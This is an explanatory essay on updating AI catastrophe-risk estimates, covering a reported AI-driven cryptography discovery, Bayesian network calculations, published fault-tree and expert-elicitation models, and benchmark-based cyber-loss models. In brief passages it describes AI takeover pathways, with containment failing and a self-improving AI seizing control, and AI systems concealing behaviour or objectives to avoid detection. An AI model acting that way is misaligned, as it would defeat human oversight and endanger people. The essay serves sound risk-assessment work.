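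*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that the relevant mathematics was advancing much faster than they had expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The agency asked them to pause the work.

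On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the attack had no practical use but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards, citing the companies' separate, undisclosed discoveries. Eight large technology firms supported the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the mixed messages that followed, which left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. The joint statement three days later was partly an attempt to clear up the confusion.

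The case affects several parameters of a risk model, and they don't all move the same way.

| Parameter | Change | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to find flaws in cryptography | Up | Raises it |
| Yearly chance of an attack on older cryptography | Up | Raises it |
| Confidence in the replacement standards | Slightly down | Raises it |
| Years that older cryptography stays in use | Down | Lowers it |
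| Chance that a government acts on an early warning | Up | Lowers it |
| US lead over foreign developers in this research | Down, if only US companies pause | Probably raises it |

The second and fourth rows combine in a simple product:

expected attacks = yearly rate × years of exposure

Suppose a forecaster had put the rate of successful attacks on an organisation's older cryptography at 1% a year, and expected the organisation to replace it in four years. That gives 4 expected attacks per 100 organisations. After the announcement, the forecaster triples the rate to 3%. The expected number is now 1.5 per 100 for organisations that speed up and finish in six months, and 12 per 100 for those that keep to the old schedule. If 30% of organisations speed up, the average is about 9 per 100, more than double the original estimate. About three-quarters would have to speed up for the average to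 fall back to 4.

A discovery can make the world safer and still be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. The weaknesses existed before anyone found them. If attackers would have found them with AI anyway, the original 1% was too low, and without the warning the true figure would have been 12 per 100. The warning from the companies' search reduced it to 9, which is still above the forecaster's estimate of 4, so the forecaster should raise that estimate to 9.

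Only schedule changes that go beyond existing plans count as an effect of the discovery. National security systems bought from 1 January already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms, and Google had already set a target of 2029. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order in June gave the most important federal systems until 2030 or 2031 and everything else until 2035, though Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. Anthropic and OpenAI went well beyond such plans when they moved their deadline from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also sped up, but a hospital with old equipment and a small budget may not be able to. No upgrade protects encrypted data that an adversary has already copied, and US agencies say that adversaries are copying and storing such data now.

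The effect of the pause is harder to judge. It leaves less for a foreign government to steal, and VandeHei says theft was one fear among intelligence officials. But it stops American researchers from finding further weaknesses before others do. In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), one source says the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in their statement.

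The government's response may be the most relevant part of the case for estimates of AI takeover. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Anyone who had assumed that governments would act only after a disaster should lower their probability that failures go uncorrected. The change should be modest, though, because code-breaking is central to the NSA's work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. Signs that a model is hiding its objectives might not get such a quick response.

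### Lower estimates after a capability gain

A few people have written that their risk estimates fell after AI improved. One person, who was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, lowered theirs from around 30% to around 25% after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Their expected dates for advanced AI hadn't changed, and the only new ability that had really surprised them was working with images. But they hadn't predicted that governments would start to take AI seriously. They also noticed that language models did not act much like agents by default, which made them less worried about misalignment over the next five years and more worried about misuse.

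This update is legitimate under the formula above because the reaction was unexpected. If they had given the reaction a 20% chance, a fall of 5 points would imply they thought it reduced the risk by about 6 points.

Another writer became more hopeful in 2026 about one step of a longer argument, the chance that people would notice a misaligned AI and stop it in time. They had feared a sudden jump from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. Instead there had been a series of smaller incidents, and companies and officials had responded. As evidence that attitudes were changing, they cited a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow development. They still put the chance of noticing and stopping such an AI in time at only 30%. Their overall estimate of catastrophic risk rose from 37.5% to 42.2% because other steps had become more worrying,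 including the expected speed of progress.

Incidents are good evidence that danger is appearing gradually, but weaker evidence that it will continue to appear gradually. A system that can conceal its behaviour produces fewer visible incidents, so the warnings could stop when people most need them. AI that speeds up its own development would also shorten the time between warnings.

Public reactions can also fade. If there is only an even chance that the attention lasts until it is needed, the GPT-4 update should have been about half as large. The US government has retreated on a related issue before, when it tried in the 1990s to control the use and export of advanced encryption and eventually failed.

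A reaction can also do harm if it starts a race. A government that learns how powerful AI is may try to build it faster than its rivals, leaving everyone less time to prepare. If the forecaster with ten years on the readiness curve thinks unready safeguards lead to catastrophe half the time, losing one year would raise their estimate by about 5 percentage points, as much as the reaction to GPT-4 lowered the other person's.

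## Calculating the update with a Bayesian network

The cryptography case changed six parameters at once, and not all in the same direction. With that many changes, a forecaster can easily miss one or count the same evidence twice. A Bayesian network keeps track of these changes. Once the forecaster has drawn the diagram and filled in its probability tables, a standard calculation gives the effect of any observation on every variable. The accuracy of the result depends on the tables, and in AI risk most of their numbers come from someone's judgment.

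### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable is a node. An arrow from one node to another means the second variable's probability depends on the first, which is called its "parent". Every node has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a starting probability.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much an early mathematics milestone should change their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They draw a network of five yes-or-no variables and fill in these invented numbers.

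| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | None | 30% |
| Early milestone | Pace | 40% if fast, 5% if slow |
| Dangerous AI by 2035 | Pace | 80% if fast, 20% if slow |
| Safeguards ready | Pace | 50% if fast, 70% if slow |
| Catastrophe | Dangerous AI and safeguards | With dangerous AI: 20% without safeguards, 2% with them. Without dangerous AI: 0 |

The probability of any complete combination is the product of one entry from each table:

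P(all five) = P(pace) × P(milestone | pace) × P(dangerous AI | pace) × P(safeguards | pace) × P(catastrophe | dangerous AI, safeguards)

Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, so without the arrows the forecaster would have to supply 31 probabilities. The network requires only 11, two of which are zero.

The network requires fewer probabilities because the forecaster left out some arrows, and each omission is a claim about the world. There is no arrow from the milestone to catastrophe because proving theorems early does not itself harm anyone. There is also no arrow between dangerous AI and safeguards, on the assumption that the pace of progress accounts for any connection between them. Someone who disagrees with the result may disagree about which arrows belong in the network.

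### How an observation travels

If progress is fast, the chance of catastrophe is

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 8.8%

and if progress is slow, it is

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 1.5%

The forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 3.7%.

Now an AI system reaches the milestone. The milestone is connected only to the pace, so the update goes there first, against the direction of the arrow. The milestone is eight times as probable under fast progress as under slow, so the odds of fast progress rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of 77%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this step diagnostic reasoning because it goes from an effect back to its possible causes. The update then follows the arrows forward from the pace. Dangerous AI becomes more likely and ready safeguards less likely, and both changes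 raise the chance of catastrophe.

| | Before | Milestone reached | Deadline passes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 30% | 77% | 21% |
| Dangerous AI by 2035 | 38% | 66% | 33% |
| Safeguards ready | 64% | 55% | 66% |
| Catastrophe | 3.7% | 7.1% | 3.0% |

Seeing the milestone nearly doubles the forecaster's estimate of the risk, while not seeing it lowers the estimate by less than a fifth. The changes differ in size because the forecaster had given the milestone only a 15.5% chance.

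The mathematics result affects the chance of catastrophe only through the pace of progress. If the forecaster already knew that progress was fast, the risk would be 8.8% with or without the milestone, because knowing the pace blocks the path between the milestone and catastrophe. Nobody knows the pace for certain, but the better a forecaster has measured it, the less a milestone changes the risk estimate. A forecaster who was already 95% sure of fast progress would raise the estimate from 8.4% to 8.8%.

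The 8.8% is also a ceiling, like the one on Carlsmith's estimate. No number of mathematics results can take this forecaster any higher.

### Removing and adding arrows

If the forecaster thinks the pace of progress doesn't affect safeguards, they could remove that arrow and fix the probability of readiness at 64%, its average in the original network. The milestone would then raise the risk from 3.2% to 5.6%, a smaller increase than before in both percentage points and proportion.

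The starting figure fell too, although no average changed. In the original network, fast progress makes dangerous AI more likely and ready safeguards less likely, so dangerous AI and unready safeguards tend to occur together. Without the arrow, the two coincide only by chance. People make the same mistake when they estimate each step of a risk model separately and multiply the averages. In this example, doing so understates the starting risk by about an eighth.

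The forecaster could also add an arrow from the milestone to safeguards, because an impressive result might persuade governments to act. Suppose the milestone adds 10 percentage points to the chance that safeguards are ready, bringing it to 60% under fast progress and 80% under slow progress. The estimated risk then rises from 3.5% to 6.0% when the milestone arrives.

With this arrow, the milestone changes the risk estimate even for someone who already knows the pace. If they know that progress is fast, the milestone lowers their estimate from 8.2% to 7.4%, because its only remaining effect is to prompt a reaction. Two people who agree on every number in the network could therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same milestone, if only one of them already knew the pace.

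### When the method explains the result

A specialised technique that suits the task and not much else could also explain an early result. The forecaster can add the existence of such a technique as a second parent of the milestone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one exists, whatever the pace of progress. The probabilities below average out to the original 40% and 5%, so the forecaster's expectations for the milestone haven't changed.

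| | Milestone if fast | Milestone if slow | Likelihood ratio | Catastrophe, after the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technique exists | 80% | 40% | 2 | 4.9% |
| No such technique | 36% | 1.1% | 32 | 8.3% |
| Forecaster doesn't know | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.1% |

The milestone alone raises the chance that the developers used a narrow technique from 10% to 34%, and it also raises the chance of fast progress. If the developers then reveal that they used a narrow technique, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls back from 7.1% to 4.9%. If they reveal that they used general methods, it rises to 8.3%.

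Statisticians call this "explaining away". Before the milestone, learning about the technique would have revealed nothing about the pace. Observing the milestone, their shared effect, connects the two as competing explanations, so evidence for one becomes evidence against the other. This is the reverse of blocking, in which observing a shared cause removes the connection between its effects.

The method is therefore worth knowing before revising any estimate. In this example, the two possible answers differ by 3.4 percentage points, which is as large as the effect of the milestone itself. General language models won the 2025 Olympiad gold, which left less to explain away than a win by a specialised prover would have.

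### Doubtful reports

Forecasters often hear of a result before they can be sure of it. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or people may have helped more than the announcement admits. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers this situation. It averages the two possible updates, weighted by how sure the forecaster is:

new risk = P(met) × risk if met + P(not met) × risk if not met

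If the forecaster is 80% sure that the system reached the milestone, the new risk is 0.8 × 7.1% + 0.2 × 3.0%, or 6.3%.

The 80% has to be the forecaster's belief after considering everything, including how unlikely the milestone seemed beforehand. This is easy to confuse with the reliability of the source. Suppose a website announces the milestone in 80% of cases where it has happened and 20% of cases where it hasn't. The forecaster started at 15.5%, so the announcement makes them only 42% sure, and their estimate of the risk rises to 4.8% instead of 6.3%.

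The rule also assumes that the report is evidence about the pace only because it is evidence about the milestone. This assumption would fail if, for example, companies exaggerate more when progress is slow and investors are nervous. The forecaster would then need to add a node for the report, with a direct arrow from the pace.

### Second milestones and double counting

Suppose a second milestone, with the same probabilities as the first, also arrives early. How much it adds to the update depends on what the two milestones have in common besides the pace.

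| Relation between the milestones | Combined likelihood ratio | Progress is fast | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, given the pace | 64 | 96% | 8.5% |
| The same narrow technique could explain both | 11 | 83% | 7.5% |
| The second merely repeats the first | 8 | 77% | 7.1% |

Double counting means using the first row when one of the others applies. A company's announcement, a news story about it and a benchmark score from the same model should share one likelihood ratio if each follows automatically from the others, even though they may feel like three pieces of evidence.

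The middle row is probably the most common case and the hardest to judge by intuition. Even a 10% chance of a shared technique reduces the combined ratio from 64 to 11, because under slow progress both milestones could then result from one lucky discovery instead of two.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. But modelling every link between parameters takes a lot of work, since five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Sometimes the extra numbers are so uncertain that they make the estimate worse.

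### Published models

Published models of AI catastrophe differ in how much they can calculate, and a capability surprise is hard to enter into most of them.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method engineers apply to nuclear power stations. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. The disaster here is an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, then takes control and does catastrophic harm. This happens only if six conditions all hold: such self-improvement is possible, someone builds the initial system, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it.

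The tree shows which combinations of failures lead to catastrophe, and where a measure such as a review board for risky research might prevent one. It can't give a probability, because Barrett and Baum judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The branch on goal safety alone ends in 30 separate failures, each of which would need a number. They did argue that the early arrival of the initial system could both lower and raise the risk. An early system might improve more slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but people would have had less time to design it safely.

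Two features of the tree would be useful in any risk model. Most branches include a catch-all node for routes nobody has thought of. Where Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one failure is enough for disaster or several must coincide, they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". The difference can be large. If two safety measures each have an independent 30% chance of failing, there is a 9% chance that both fail and a 51% chance that at least one does.

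A fault tree contains only causes of the disaster, so it has no natural place for an Olympiad medal, which is only a symptom of fast progress. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers more of the path from evidence to risk. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI, including analogies with other forms of intelligence, routes to advanced AI, the speed of its improvement, and ways of losing control. A reader can trace how a belief about sudden jumps in capability affects the usefulness of a particular kind of safety research. The project's software could accept probabilities, but the project mainly produced the map.

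A later model from the same project, described in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, does calculate a probability. Users enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises or select those of the experts who reviewed his report. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often abstract arguments about the future turn out wrong. The median of the reviewers' estimates was 9.15%, with a very wide spread.

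An unstated assumption that the premises are independent can strongly affect the model's output. When the software fits a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise and combines the curves, half of the resulting distribution lies below 1%. A likely reason is that reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the rest, and fitting the curves separately loses this correlation.

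The model is also of limited use for updating, because its inputs are the six probabilities themselves. Someone who has just seen a surprising result still has to decide how far to change the probability of the timing premise. The model does include a warning about double counting, which is that the number of arguments for a position doesn't show how strong it is, since most of them share assumptions. Participants in a workshop on the model also criticised its structure. They found, for example, that Carlsmith's $1 trillion of damage was an awkward intermediate step for scenarios in which AI systems gain power quietly and legally.

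Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubted that fault trees could simply be transferred from engineering. An assessor can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but modern AI doesn't divide up so neatly, and it may find ways to fail that nobody drew on the diagram. Their framework has assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, trace routes from these to harm, and record every assumption. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise its suggested formula for likelihood:

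P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

The framework gives its answers in broad bands, roughly orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This makes it suitable for comparing many risks about which little is known, but poor at showing how a surprise changes the estimate of one risk. The milestone in the worked example nearly doubled the estimated risk, from 3.7% to 7.1%, but both figures would fall in a band from 1% to 10%, so an assessor could apply the framework correctly and report no change.

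In their newer paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for updating. Their Bayesian networks would combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and recalculate the chance of crossing a danger threshold whenever new evidence arrives. They illustrate the structure with AI-written phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, covered in a later section, are more quantitative.

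Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. A chapter of the thesis, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, estimates that formalising one argument by hand takes 200 to 400 expert hours, and updating it later could mean rebuilding most of it. Meyer's system takes minutes, but it extracts arguments imperfectly and its validation is preliminary. An argument can also easily change when it is formalised. The chapter, for example, lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises that differ from the ones he published, and their product is 6.4%, not the 5% the chapter reports.

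### Finding the numbers that matter

Nobody has data for most of the tables in a network about AI catastrophe. Where a little data exists, Jackson and colleagues suggest combining it with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert gives one step of an attack a 40% chance of success, and the modeller counts this opinion as 10 attempts, 4 of them successful. If five real attempts all fail, the estimate becomes 4 in 15, or 27%. This method works for a step that researchers can test repeatedly, but not for human extinction.

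Sensitivity analysis shows which of the invented numbers deserve more work. The modeller changes one number at a time and recalculates. Here are the results of halving and doubling the odds for five of the numbers in the example.

| Number changed | Range tried | Catastrophe after the milestone | Multiple of the earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without safeguards (20%) | 11% to 33% | 4.3% to 11.5% | 1.9 to 2.0 |
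| Safeguards ready if fast (50%) | 33% to 67% | 9.0% to 5.3% | 2.0 to 1.8 |
| Progress is fast (30%) | 18% to 46% | 6.1% to 7.9% | 2.2 to 1.6 |
| Milestone if slow (5%) | 2.6% to 9.5% | 7.8% to 6.2% | 2.1 to 1.7 |
| Dangerous AI if slow (20%) | 11% to 33% | 7.0% to 7.4% | 2.2 to 1.7 |

The chance of catastrophe without safeguards has by far the largest effect on the final risk, but almost no effect on the size of the update, because changing it multiplies the estimates before and after the milestone by nearly the same factor. Two people whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of three can therefore agree that the milestone roughly doubles the risk.

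The size of the update depends more on how likely fast progress seemed beforehand and how likely the milestone was under slow progress. Forecasters can research both using past predictions and their outcomes, which makes these probabilities somewhat easier to check than the number that most affects the risk itself.

The experts at the workshop made a similar point about comparing whole models. Two models may give very different figures for expected damage but still identify the same countermeasure as the most helpful, which may be enough to make a decision. The experts favoured keeping several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and using large differences between their results to decide which assumptions to examine.

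But changing the numbers can't reveal a missing arrow. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, which is a serious limitation when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. One remedy is to use separate nodes for each year, so that AI in 2027 affects the pace of research in 2028, but the number of probabilities grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted extra detail was worthwhile when the data are this poor, since it can make a guess look precise.

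### Results that no hypothesis predicted

Suppose the milestone had been a hundred times less likely under both hypotheses, with a probability of 0.4% under fast progress and 0.05% under slow progress. The likelihood ratio would still be 8, so the network's answer would still be 7.1%. That answer doesn't reflect how unlikely the milestone was overall, which was about 1 in 650.

An event like that is a reason to doubt the whole network. Perhaps neither "fast" nor "slow" describes what is happening, or perhaps the forecaster badly misjudged the task. A catch-all hypothesis in the style of Barrett and Baum helps detect this. Suppose the forecaster gives "something else" a 1% probability, and the milestone a 50% chance if that hypothesis is true. With the original probabilities, reaching the milestone raises the probability of "something else" only to 3%, and the forecaster can keep using the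 network. With the much smaller probabilities, it rises to 77%.

At that point the network can no longer give a useful estimate of the risk, because nobody has filled in the tables for "something else". If the chance of catastrophe under "something else" is 1%, the total risk is about 2%, and if it is 30%, the total is about 25%. The forecaster needs to work out what the unknown possibility is, add it as a hypothesis with its own arrows, and estimate its tables.

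The AI Futures Project faced a milder version of this problem when METR's findings about Anthropic were unlikely under its model. The team discarded the simulated histories that didn't fit the findings. This is legitimate if the model's structure is sound, but if it isn't, the few remaining histories may fit for the wrong reasons.

As a simple precaution, modelers can use the whole network to calculate the probability of every possible outcome before each important result. If an outcome with a probability below, say, 1% then occurs, they should review the network's arrows as well as its numbers. One such event is only weak evidence of a mistake, since even a correct network that covers hundreds of results will occasionally give a low probability to something that happens. Most of the workshop's participants wanted models revised when the evidence changes substantially, not only on a fixed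 schedule. They also recommended recording the assumptions behind each parameter, so that the people who maintain a model can find which ones a new result has undermined.

After a surprise, it is easy to revise the network's structure by inventing a hypothesis that makes the result look likely. Counting that result as evidence for the hypothesis then uses it twice. The new hypothesis should start with roughly the probability it would have deserved before the surprise, though this is hard to judge honestly in hindsight. Its predictions about future results are a fairer test.

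## Models that turn a benchmark score into expected cyber harm

Most published risk models don't take benchmark scores as input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine that do, built by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They cover AI-assisted cybercrime, sabotage and espionage, and each converts an AI system's scores on hacking benchmarks into an expected yearly loss in dollars. The models specify in advance which parameters a new score will change and by how much, but they don't estimate the chance of human extinction.

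AI companies usually add safeguards when a system passes a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues object that a threshold doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

### From a score to a yearly loss

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. At one end is an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 who redirects a small firm's invoice payments. At the other is a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs. The models all use the same four factors:

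expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modellers first estimated a baseline, the loss if attackers had no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide breaches.

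To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. The attack succeeds only if every step does. If B is the AI system's benchmark score,

P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

Each step is conditional only on the one before it. This is enough because an attack stops at the first failure, so an attacker who has completed step 2 must also have completed step 1.

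Small gains at several steps can combine into a large one. In the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, five of the steps have baseline probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, so an attacker completes all five about 11% of the time. If AI added 10 percentage points to each, that figure would about double, to 23%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the increase is limited because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Certain success at all five steps would multiply the loss by about 9, while the model's other three factors have no such limit.

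### The score as a shared cause

Each model is a Bayesian network with benchmark scores as its root nodes. Arrows run from the scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the steps and the damage, so a new score can change all four factors at once.

SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, which the modellers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI used AI systems' scores at finding these flaws without hints. The modellers tied each parameter to whichever benchmark they thought more relevant.

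The shared root also captures some of the dependence between steps. In an invented example, attackers are equally likely to have a strong or a weak AI system. Each of two steps succeeds 80% of the time with the strong system and 20% with the weak one, so the average for each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both steps, but the correct figure is 34%, the average of 64% with the strong system and 4% with the weak one. SaferAI's experts avoided this error by estimating every step for an AI system of a stated ability.

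This works only for dependence between steps that comes from the AI system. A badly defended company makes every step of an attack easier, whatever the AI's benchmark score. The models capture that effect only to the extent that experts account for it when they estimate each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step succeeded.

Converting a score into an input also takes some approximation. The experts estimated each parameter on the assumption that an AI system could solve a particular task and every easier one, but real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent known to the modellers in October 2025 had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on SaferAI's list of 47, ordered from easiest to hardest. The modellers added these ranks, which came to 113, and treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, whose ranks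 add up to 105. This credited the agent with 12 flaws it hadn't found and left out the three hardest it had found.

The inputs are coarse as well. Human experts made estimates for only five of the Cybench tasks, including the 11th and 24th in order of difficulty but none in between. An AI system could therefore go from solving the 11 easiest tasks to solving the 23 easiest without changing the experts' estimate of the loss.

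### Human and simulated experts

No data connect benchmark scores to crime, so experts have to estimate the connection. SaferAI first tried this on a single step, a criminal group's development and use of malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gave experts a baseline 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

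The range was wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For an AI system able to solve the fourth of five increasingly hard tasks, final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The more worried group reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that contest puzzles are isolated exercises, while real malware involves many connected problems. Testing AI on more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend directly measuring how much AI helps people with each step. They had only seven experts, and they excluded the answers of two who had misread the question.

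For the nine full models, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated the parameters again.

This process takes weeks or months, so the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

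The modellers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, a computer draws a random value for each parameter from a single expert's ranges and calculates the loss. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, the simulation preserves that pattern. The model based on Carlsmith's reviewers lost it because it fitted each premise separately.

The modellers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, if those for attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower, the expected loss would be about one-sixteenth as large. In the actual results, the human experts' estimate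 of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The human estimates may be wrong. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. But if the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

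### Results at two levels of ability

Murray and colleagues calculated the losses for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a "saturated" level, at which AI can reliably do all the benchmark tasks. At the 2025 level, AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses were considerably higher still at the saturated level. The seven-of-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the modellers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference.

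None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The largest increase at the 2025 level was in the amateur phishing scenario. This is one of the least reliable results, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, and all the estimates came from simulated experts. The simulated experts based the increase on AI's ability to write personalised emails, which the two benchmarks measure only indirectly.

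Uncertainty grew with ability in almost every scenario. In the human estimates, the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few extreme outcomes had a large effect on it. Two people could report very different increases from the same results if one used the average and the other the median.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers had the AI systems of 2025. Part of the reason might be real. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest probably came from the shape of the estimates. For quantities, the modellers used a distribution with this average:

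average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $100,000 but could range from $20,000 to $1 million, with an average of about $237,000. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely damage is $110,000, with a range from $60,000 to $200,000, which lowers the average to about $117,000. The expert thinks AI makes a typical attack slightly worse, but the expected loss falls by about half because the expert left out the rare, very expensive cases. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

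### Dividing an increase among the factors

The modellers compared logarithms to calculate how much each factor contributed to an increase. In the invented example below, AI raises all four factors.

| Factor | Multiple of the baseline | Natural log | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.2 | 0.18 | 19% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 43% |
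| Damage per success | 1.3 | 0.26 | 28% |
| Expected loss | 2.57 | 0.95 | 100% |

Adding the four percentage increases (20%, 10%, 50% and 30%) wouldn't work, because they total 110% while the expected loss rises by 157%. The other 47 percentage points come from the factors multiplying each other and can't be assigned to any single factor. The logarithms of the four multipliers add up exactly to the logarithm of the overall multiplier.

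A factor that falls has a negative share, and the modellers scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If damage had fallen to 0.9 times the baseline in this example, its share would be −13% and the share for the chance of success would be 51%.

The shares help in deciding which estimate to check first. If the chance of success had not changed, the expected loss would be only 1.7 times the baseline. If attempts had not changed, it would still be 2.3 times. The shares don't show how large the increase is, because squaring all four multiples would raise the expected loss to 6.6 times the baseline and leave every share unchanged.

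### The benchmarks in 2026

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, reached its ceiling within months. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved an average of 93% of the challenges with one attempt at each, and all of them within 30 attempts. Anthropic then declared the benchmark saturated. In April, its Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt. Huang quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". Anthropic left out a few of the 40 challenges in both tests, but that hardly affects the conclusion.

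| | Cybench | BountyBench (finding flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score used for October 2025 | 55% | 12.5% |
| Hardest task credited to AI at that level | 19th of 42 | 14th of 47 |
| Task that defines the saturated level | 38th of 42 | 47th of 47 |
| Best score in the 2026 sources | 100% | 12.5% |

The BountyBench score comes from the original paper, *BountyBench* (2025), which tested ten agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page, part of a database of test results, still listed only ten in July 2026. Today's AI systems would almost certainly score much higher. Two of them have since broken through a simulated company network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Leaving the BountyBench input at its 2025 value because no newer scores are available would assume that AI systems haven't improved.

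The network can handle this, because a user can enter a probability for each level instead of a single score. Suppose one scenario has an expected loss of $100 million a year without AI and $200 million at the October 2025 level. The loss is $300 million if AI has reached the ceiling only on Cybench, and $600 million if it has reached the ceiling on both Cybench and BountyBench. A forecaster who is 70% sure that current systems would also reach the BountyBench ceiling should expect a loss of $510 million.

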